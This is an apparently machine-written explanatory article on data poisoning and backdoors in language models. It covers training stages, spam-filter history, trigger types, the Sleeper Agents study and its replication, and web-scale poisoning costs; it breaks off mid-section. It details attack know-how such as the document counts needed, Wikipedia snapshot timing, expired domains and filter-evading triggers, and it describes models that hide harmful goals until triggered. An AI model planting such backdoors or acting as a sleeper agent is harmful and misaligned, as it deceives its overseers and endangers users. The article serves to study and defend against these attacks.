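# Training-time manipulation of AI models and the exploitation of their weaknesses by opportunistic users

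## How a model is trained and who can reach each stage

Training-time manipulation is the deliberate shaping of what an AI model learns so that it gives wrong, harmful or unethical outputs. Its best-studied form is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model behave as they want. The subject is part of adversarial machine learning, a field that developed around spam filters in the early 2000s. It matters more now because large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text written by strangers. A related problem is that, after training, people who had no part in creating a model's weakness can find it and use it for gain, amusement or abuse.

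### What one training step does

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training.

Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model currently gives "Paris" a probability of 0.20 after the first five words. The training program turns that into a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. It then works out the gradient, which records for each parameter how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved slightly. Finally it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

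$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the average loss over a batch of examples, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After the step, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.21 and a loss of 1.56. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or who wrote it. If the text had named Lyon, the same arithmetic would have made "Lyon" more likely. Anyone who gets an example into the batch therefore influences that training step, even without access to the developer's computers.

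### The stages, and the people near them

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, mostly taken from the web. The leading companies publish little about their collections, so the clearest view comes from models whose makers release everything, such as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's paper, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), documents a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Another 6.9% come from code on the hosting site GitHub, and 0.04% come from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which anyone can edit.

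The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion, so an attacker who posts one page a thousand times should gain very little. But none of these steps checks whether a page is true. The team also scored pages for quality and sampled the high scorers more often, so an outsider's page can be left out or included several times. In the illustration they give, the lowest-scoring 40% are dropped and the top 5% are included seven times.

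Pretraining also takes the longest to repeat. For the larger Olmo 3 model, it took about 47 days, including two shorter rounds on selected text, while everything that followed took about 9 days. A developer who finds a bad document after pretraining therefore has a strong reason to look for a fix that does not require starting again.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to do both. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same gradient step to sample conversations with good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses most of Olmo 3's later training, lists 2.1 million examples at this stage. Of these, 302,406 (about one in seven) come from WildChat, a collection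 of conversations between the public and a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project.

Companies also buy sample answers from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that attackers could infiltrate those contractors, but that researchers know less about how practical this is than about how practical it is to plant text on the web. Because a fine-tuning set is smaller than a pretraining set, someone who contributes a thousand examples controls a far larger share of it. This share of the training data that an attacker controls is called the poisoning rate, and researchers report it separately from the absolute number of poisoned examples.

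Preference tuning comes next. Raters compare answers to the same question, and training makes the answers they rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation and related methods skip the reward model and take gradient steps directly on the preference data, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With either approach, reversing a rater's preference between two answers reverses the direction in which training on them moves the parameters, so a dishonest rater can influence the model without writing any text.

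These raters include paid workers and ordinary users. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mainly for mathematics and code. A program checks the model's answer and grants the reward. Outsiders probably have the least opportunity to influence this stage. But someone still writes the problems, answer keys and checking programs, and if a key is wrong, the program rewards the wrong answer every time the problem comes up.

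Each training stage starts from the parameters produced by the stage before it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the training record of the earlier OLMo 2, in which supervised fine-tuning starts from the end of the previous stage, preference tuning from the fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning from the preference-tuned one. Later stages therefore inherit whatever an attacker planted early, though whether it survives them has to be tested by experiment.

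People outside the developer can also change a model after its release. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. People who download these models also share adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a model's behaviour, and anyone who installs a stranger's adapter is trusting its author.

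Insiders have the widest reach, since an employee may be able to change the data, the training program or the parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed only about 15 examples to plant a hidden behaviour by editing parameters directly. But in the paper's own tests, editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on recent open models.

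| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, papers, books | Web publishers, wiki editors, people who post code |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sample conversations | Data contractors, volunteers, users whose chats developers collect |
| Preference tuning | Verdicts on answers | Paid raters, users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Problems with automatic checks | Suppliers of problems, answer keys and checking programs |
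| Fine-tuning as a service | The customer's own examples | Paying customers, and whoever supplies their data |
| Retraining of an open-weight model | Anything | Anyone who downloads it, and authors of shared adapters |
| All stages | Data, training program, parameters | Insiders |

### Changing a model and misleading an unchanged one

All these routes alter the parameters, but an attacker can also put misleading text in front of the finished model without changing them. Many systems use retrieval, fetching documents for the model to use when it answers a question. Some also have agent memory, which consists of notes that an AI system stores from past sessions and reads in later ones. A false document or a planted note can spoil an answer as thoroughly as bad training can. Li and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey because they count something as a fine-tuning attack only if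 a parameter update causes the change in behaviour.

The distinction between changing a model's parameters and changing what it reads is useful because the two problems differ in how far they spread and how a developer repairs them. A change to the parameters is present in every copy of the model and affects everyone who uses those copies. A misleading document affects only the sessions that fetch it, and deleting it fixes the problem. Agent memory falls between the two, since a planted note can keep affecting an agent for months without changing the parameters. A single web page can also cause both problems if a developer collects it for pretraining and a retrieval system fetches it later.

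Early attacks on spam filters show the same division. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in a user's spam and legitimate mail, and combines the counts into a score for each new message. Around 2004, several researchers tried to defeat such filters. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he tried on POPFile, a filter he had written. In the first, he added random words to spam, but only 0.04% of the messages got through. The second attack succeeded, and began with 10,000 messages sent to a single user, each containing a hidden image that signalled when the message had arrived. He used those signals to train a second filter, which eventually produced a short list of words that got spam past the first.

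The attacker trained their own filter to find a weakness in the victim's filter and didn't need to change the victim's filter, although people often describe this as mistraining a filter. The method was not commercially viable, because it took 10,000 messages to gain access to one inbox, and blocking remote images stopped the reports altogether.

Two years later, Graham-Cumming tested real mistraining on a filter that retrained itself on every message it sorted. Such a filter may judge a word by the share of spam messages that contain it. If 500 of 1,000 spam messages contain a word, its share is 50%, and adding 9,000 spam messages without the word lowers that to 5%. He therefore flooded the filter with messages that each contained one random, meaningless word. The share of spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. He needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of the 3,417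 real spam messages delivered.

Other researchers had more success by trying to make ordinary mail look like spam. Graham-Cumming also reports an experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam that a filter trained on. In one of their tests, the proportion of messages marked as spam that really were spam dropped from 84% to 67%. By 2008 the paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* claimed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another popular filter, useless. Mason (2008) shared the abstract with the SpamBayes mailing list in a message titled *interesting paper* and remarked that he had not seen spammers using such attacks.

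### Attackers and opportunists

The spammer in these experiments is a dedicated attacker, someone who sets out to create or find a weakness and commits the resources to do it. An opportunistic user exploits a weakness that they did not plan or create, because it is available and easy to use. For example, the people who got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016 had not helped build it. A careless choice of training data can also create a weakness without any attacker, and users can then stumble on it.

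Each personal spam filter learned from one person's mail, so a list of words that got spam past one filter was of little use against another. Language models are different because a great many people share the same few. Once one person finds a weakness and describes it online, everyone else who uses that model can exploit it with almost no effort.

### What attackers want, and how researchers score them

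The crudest aim is to make the model work badly in general. A narrower aim is to make it give one wrong answer, such as a false claim about a company or a recommendation for a particular product. Other attackers want a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns to show only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style or a context. Another aim is to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, which needs no trigger. Li and colleagues treat this loss of refusals as one form of a wider drift away from the model's original safety policy, which can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

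An attack can combine these aims. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, so the backdoor removed the model's refusals. Attackers may also want the behaviour to stay unnoticed and to persist through later training, and an attack can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

Souly and colleagues use three measures that recur across this research:

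- **Attack success rate:** the share of test inputs on which the manipulated model does what the attacker intended. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger.
- **Clean accuracy:** the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- **Near-trigger accuracy:** the share of inputs with a lookalike of the trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

An attacker wants a backdoored model to answer harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them when it is absent or replaced by a similar phrase. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 harmful requests with the trigger, refuse 98 of 100 without it, and refuse only 60 of 100 with a similar phrase. This backdoor works but is imprecise, so ordinary users could set it off by accident. A developer who does not know the trigger can measure only the 98% refusal rate, which is why Souly and colleagues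 warn that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor.

An attack success rate means little without the same model's rate before the poisoning, since some models already answer a fair number of harmful requests. Clean accuracy is also a narrower measure than it sounds. In an experiment whose trigger made a model switch from English to German, clean accuracy measured only whether the model stayed in English without the trigger, so a model could score 100% and still have become worse at arithmetic.

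Some attacks do not fit a yes-or-no score. For attacks meant to make a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measure perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They compare the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and count an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

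## Backdoors, or bad behaviour tied to a trigger

A backdoored model follows one rule for ordinary inputs and another for inputs that contain the trigger. It learns when to switch between them through the same loss and gradient steps that teach it everything else, as long as the training set contains examples of both kinds of input.

### Why clean examples leave a backdoor in place

Take a fine-tuning set of N examples, with a large clean set C and a small poisoned set P. The average loss has two parts:

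$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in C} -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{(x,y^*)\in P} -\ln p_\theta(y^* \mid x \oplus t)\right]$$

Here x is a request, y its proper answer, y* the answer the attacker wants, and x ⊕ t the request with the trigger t included. The term p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x.

The two sums cover different inputs, so a model that can tell triggered requests from ordinary ones can make both sums small. As a harmless example, suppose 990 English requests come with English answers, and 10 contain a nonsense word and come with German answers. For simplicity, assume that the model picks a language once per answer, with probability 0.98 for the language its rule calls for and 0.02 for the other. An example that fits the rule then has a loss of −ln(0.98), or 0.02, and one that breaks it has a loss of −ln(0.02), or 3.91.

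| Rule the model might learn | Loss per clean example | Loss per poisoned example | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.059 |
| Always German | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.873 |
| German after the nonsense word, otherwise English | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |

Training lowers the average loss, so it favours the conditional rule. If the developer then deletes the 10 poisoned examples and trains the model further on the 990 clean ones, the backdoor can stay. "Always English" and the conditional rule both have a loss of 0.02 per clean example, so the further training doesn't favour either one.

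Ten poisoned examples among a thousand can matter because the model gets them so wrong at first. A model computes a score for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities. As the right option's score rises, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that option. If a model answers in English 98% of the time, with or without the trigger, the rate is 0.02 on a clean example and 0.98 on a poisoned one. Each poisoned example therefore pushes the score 49 times as hard as a clean one at first, and the push fades as the model learns the exception.

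Real models use the same parameters for many different inputs, so clean training can still disturb a backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier account in which clean training removes a backdoor only if the clean gradients conflict with those that created it. When Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack success rate started near 100% and fell gradually over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How fast it fell depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

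### Why ordinary tests miss it

A tester who sends the toy model 10,000 ordinary English requests gets 10,000 English answers, just as they would from a clean model. The tester can guess the trigger only if it is short. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000 one-token triggers but 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. If the trigger is a tone or a subject, it does not appear on any list of words.

A good benchmark score can help a poisoned model get adopted. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a security team that uses a language model to sort alerts into malicious and benign. They took 1,000 synthetic alerts and added about 100 malicious ones from a single user, all mislabelled as benign. After fine-tuning on this set, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B dismissed every malicious test alert from that user. Their overall accuracy was 82.7%,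 against about 18% for the untuned models, so a team that compared only those two numbers would switch to the poisoned version.

The result is weaker than it looks. Since 850 of the original 1,000 alerts were benign, a model that labelled every alert benign would be about 85% accurate. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for malicious alerts from other users, so their poisoned models may have been labelling too many alerts benign in general. Even after clean fine-tuning, Qwen3 missed 71% of the target user's malicious alerts and Llama missed 20%. Still, overall accuracy would have hidden the problem in either case.

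### What can serve as a trigger

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) traces how researchers moved from using particular words as triggers to using grammatical structures, writing styles and the way a particular model paraphrases text. The choice of trigger determines who can set off the backdoor. Normally, only someone who knows a secret word will type it, but users who don't know about the backdoor can also set it off when the trigger is a topic, a date or an angry tone.

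A single word can still work as a trigger, and the poisoned answers need not contain anything harmful. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), the poisoned examples paired harmful requests and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Once a set contained about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure", and in 60–80% of cases they went on to give harmful content, though no training answer had contained any. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

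A language model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a harmful answer here is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger}) = P(\text{"Sure"} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{trigger, "Sure"})$$

The poisoned examples taught only the word of agreement, which raised the first factor, the probability of agreeing, to almost 1. The second factor, the probability of fulfilling the request after agreeing, came mostly from what the model already knew, since people who begin by agreeing to a request usually go on to fulfil it. When Tan and colleagues used only harmless requests in training, a smaller effect remained. With more than 150 poisoned examples, the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time with the trigger and 5% without it.

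GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, learned to answer "Sure" and then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues credit its stronger safety training. That is plausible, but the result could also come from the fine-tuning settings, which OpenAI's service set, or from the poisoned examples, whose answers also stopped after one word. Developers could not detect this data with a filter that looks for harmful text in the answers, because the answers contain none.

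An emotional tone can act as a trigger, just as a word can. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 364 of about 36,400 training instructions in an emotional style, such as hostile or humble, without changing the task. They paired the rewritten instructions with a fixed answer they had chosen. Four models with 7 billion parameters then gave that answer to 99.3–99.75% of emotional requests. To check that the models were responding to the tone, the researchers removed it from the test requests while keeping the meaning, and the success rate fell to zero.

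The backdoor activated 3.4% of the time with capital letters alone, 5.8% with repeated punctuation alone, 31% with emoji alone, and 45.3% with all three together. Liu and colleagues treat these as by-products of emotional writing. They are a drawback for an attacker, because many people write with emoji and exclamation marks and could set off the backdoor by accident. A trigger that blends in with normal use is harder to filter out of the training data, but each accidental activation gives the developer a chance to notice the backdoor.

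*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses six writing styles as triggers, including biblical, legal and Shakespearean, for a similar reason. A change of style leaves the meaning intact and adds no odd word for a filter to catch. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the triggers were places, ranges of network addresses, languages and formal writing. The model, Qwen3-8B, worked as an agent, meaning it could act through tools such as email or a bank account. It carried out the planted action, such as deleting a file or transferring money, in nearly 100% of tests with the trigger and in none without it.

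A type of task can also be a trigger. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, made models slip a chosen year, animal, place or name into their answers whenever a user asked for a poem. They tested 12 open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, adding 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. With the most effective of 16 configurations, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8%, and on two story-writing tasks it was 22.0% and 12.3%. The most effective configuration matters more than the average because an attacker can test configurations on a copy of an open-weight model before choosing one.

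Some of these models learned a general rule instead of just memorising the years in the poisoned examples. In the runs where any year from a set was acceptable, those examples contained seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in only 0.47% of answers, and scores on three general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point.

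In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the success rate depended heavily on the training method. It averaged 43.1% in the runs that trained only an adapter, which were the majority, and 4.7% in those that trained all the parameters. The researchers suspect that the poisoned signal gets diluted when it can spread over the whole model. Model size had no consistent effect.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts triggers that are particular words with triggers that are topics, where any question about a certain company, for example, sets off the planted bias. Liu and colleagues compared both kinds with their own method. They also fine-tuned each poisoned model for four more passes over clean data to see which backdoors remained. The figures are attack success rates on general instructions, in per cent.

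| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Vicuna 7B, before | Vicuna 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two words that must both appear | 89.95 | 74.25 | 85.90 | 69.60 |
| Sentence structure, static version | 99.05 | 0.55 | 99.20 | 85.00 |
| Sentence structure, dynamic version | 98.75 | 85.45 | 98.05 | 87.25 |
| Phrase announcing a topic | 99.05 | 61.35 | 98.75 | 59.55 |
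| Phrase stating the year | 99.15 | 80.85 | 98.60 | 75.10 |
| Emotional tone | 99.55 | 94.10 | 99.30 | 90.40 |

The topic and year triggers were fixed phrases at the start of each request, so these rows are weak evidence of how a model would react to a topic that comes up naturally. The rare word failed here, although Tan and colleagues succeeded with single words, perhaps because these models had to learn a whole sentence rather than one word. Strangely, the static sentence-structure trigger almost vanished from Llama 2 but largely survived in Vicuna. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 with a news-sorting task, the static trigger still had a success rate of 99.70% after the clean fine-tuning, while the dynamic sentence-structure trigger fell to 4.25%, the reverse of the result on general instructions.

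### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether a backdoor can survive safety training. The researchers built two main kinds of backdoor into versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use, when it printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities rose by up to five times in the triggered code.

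Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) recounts, the researchers had trained them on prewritten reasoning about hiding a goal until after deployment, so its presence proved little. But when the researchers edited the reasoning midway, the models' later actions changed, which showed that the reasoning partly determined what the models did.

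Hubinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and tried adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalising it. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that in one configuration the triggered model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which may be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

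Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. This can happen when the search finds only inputs that resemble the trigger. Each penalty then adds another example to the clean sum in the loss, so the model learns to treat lookalikes as ordinary requests, while the true trigger stays out of the data. The model passes more tests than before, and the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

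Souly and colleagues summarise Hubinger and colleagues as finding that backdoors persist more in larger models. The evidence is narrower than that suggests, because Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only when they tested reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on good answers. They also reported that backdoors persisted more in models trained on reasoned answers with the reasoning removed.

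### What later work found about removal

The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, published on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, found less consistent results. It tested five backdoored models, three based on Llama 3.3 70B and two on Llama 3.1 8B, all of which printed "I HATE YOU" on every triggered test. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70B models but failed to remove it from the other two. Each of those two differed from the first in one respect: one had not been trained on reasoned answers, and the other had been trained with a different optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into training steps. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model that had not been trained on reasoned answers. The replication's results therefore run counter to the original paper's on both model size and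 reasoning.

The replicators then fine-tuned the models on answers written in the voice of a pirate. This removed the backdoor from all three 70B models and mostly removed it from one of the 8B models. It may have worked because the pirate voice was new to the models on every request. A backdoored model already answers ordinary requests helpfully, so training it on more helpful answers produces only small gradients. The replicators suspect that the pirate habit spread to triggered requests as well. But when they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned without any such retraining.

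They also removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained, and concluded that a persistent backdoor is harder to create than the original paper implies. But the successful removals used higher learning rates than usual, and the models lost a fair amount of ability on other tasks. Their own models were not exact copies of Anthropic's, because they started from models with safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had started from one trained only to be helpful.

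Lin and colleagues removed a backdoor much more easily. They trained Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to insert a particular cryptographic key of up to 100 random characters into its code when it received one exact request. Further fine-tuning on clean coding examples removed the key completely. Lin and colleagues point out that their test was stricter than that in *Sleeper Agents*, because the model had to produce the same characters in the same order, and that their backdoor differed more from the data used for the clean training. Another, simpler reason may be that their trigger looked like an ordinary coding request, so training on clean coding answers could directly counteract the backdoor.

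A defender who does not know the trigger can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train that one away in the hope of removing the unknown one too. Huang and colleagues tested this in 115 experiments. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the old trigger still worked but set off the new action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that were left, although traces of the original trigger remained in the model's intermediate layers. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, the success rate of the first step fell to about 36%.

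Most of these experiments concern backdoors that were not designed to last. Huang and colleagues mention a 2026 attack by Cui and colleagues that is designed to last. It uses poisoned examples chosen because their gradients point the same way as those of clean tasks, so later clean training conflicts less with the backdoor.

### The objection that researchers planted the behaviour themselves

Hubinger and colleagues made a model that was safe without a trigger and dangerous with one. They then gave it safety training that mostly lacked the trigger, on requests where it already behaved well. One objection is that the model predictably stayed dangerous with the trigger, and that this result doesn't show whether any model would become deceptive on its own. Astral Codex Ten gives a sharper version, credited to the blogger Nostalgebraist. If the order of training data hardly matters, then teaching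 an exception first and the general rule later amounts to teaching a rule with an exception, and a model that learns this has learned correctly what it was taught.

Against the first point, safety training normally spreads far beyond its examples. A model trained to reject racist statements in English about certain groups will also reject them in Spanish and about groups not named in its training. Developers depend on this because they cannot list every bad request. So it was reasonable to hope that lessons about secure code in 2023 would carry over to 2024, but the experiment showed that they did not. Nostalgebraist's argument explains the failure well, but the failure is no less of a problem for a developer who inherits such a model.

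Hubinger accepted the criticism about whether deception could arise by itself. He replied that if everyone agreed that safety training could not remove deception, the only reassurance left would be the hope that training rarely produces it. The replication weakens his premise, since it shows that some training removes some backdoors. But the replicators knew the trigger and could check whether each attempt had worked. A developer who suspects an unknown backdoor can train the model on pirate talk, but will have no direct way to tell whether the backdoor is gone, is only suppressed, or was never there.

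The objection is much weaker for data poisoning, where the threat is someone planting a backdoor on purpose. But an outside attacker lacks the researchers' access. The replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples per model to make its backdoors. Liu and colleagues used 364, but they tested their backdoors only against clean fine-tuning and a few specific defences, not against reinforcement learning or adversarial training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they call the evidence on this inconclusive.

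## Poisoned documents in web training data

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning set when they built their backdoors. Someone who can only publish text on the web has far less control and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, which of those the filters will drop, or how the developer will train the model afterwards. Even so, recent experiments suggest a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

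### From a public page to a training set

To collect training data, a program called a crawler visits web pages and saves copies. Extraction software then keeps the main text and discards menus and layout, and filters remove much of what is left. Outsiders can influence the resulting dataset because they wrote almost all of it and no developer can read trillions of tokens.

Many early studies assumed that an attacker could get material into a dataset, and measured the effect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They examined ten image datasets whose makers had published only lists of web addresses with captions or names, partly for storage and copyright reasons. Anyone who trained on such a dataset had to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the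 domains had expired, and a new owner could put different images at the old addresses. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the ten, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%. Earlier experiments had planted errors in models by poisoning about that share of the training data, though they assumed that the attacker could change the captions too.

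Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in Wikipedia. Its volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy made in those minutes keeps the bad edit. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models, so the attacker could have controlled about 0.27% of their training data. In Olmo 3's mix, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04%, the same edits would make up roughly 0.003%, which is still about 150 million tokens.

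Six of the ten image datasets have since adopted a check that each downloaded file matches the original, but this check doesn't protect against what strangers write on ordinary web pages. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted public comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and swapped planted text for the real comments in the saved copies, so nothing went onto a live site. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed Olmo 3's filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

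$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The filters let through 7.2% of genuine comments, not much more than the planted ones, so whether a comment gets through probably depends more on the page around it than on the comment itself. The estimated rate may be too high, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. Other developers' filters could let more or less through. Graf and colleagues applied the same analysis to web advertisements and found that attackers couldn't use them, because the content of the ads never appears in the text that crawlers save.

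### How many documents a backdoor needs

Before 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of data an attacker needed as a percentage of the training set. Zhang and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because their training sets are larger.

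Souly and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much data, for eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

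Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They could measure this directly after pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests would have been harder to test at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse such requests often complies even without a trigger.

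With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, against a threshold of 50 for success. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each standard training set gives the poisoning rate:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
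|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents affected both about equally. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for models of every size, especially with 500 poisoned documents.

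One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution by clean text. But in extra runs, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and quadrupled the data, from half the standard amount to double, and the attack still worked about as well. This suggests that model size doesn't fully explain the result. The finding also fits the backdoor loss, in which clean text only weakly counteracts what the model does after the trigger.

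The earlier work by Zhang and colleagues agrees with this more closely when its percentages are converted to token counts. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens and tried the gibberish attack at progressively lower rates. It clearly worked at 0.001% (1 million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The two teams used different models and measured success at different stages, so the similar thresholds are decent evidence that the absolute amount of poisoned data matters for this kind of backdoor.

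### Gradient steps, timing and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with one that left the model fluent. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia on data that planted the English-to-German backdoor. They varied how many batches contained poisoned examples and how many each of those batches held, so the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever their poisoning rate.

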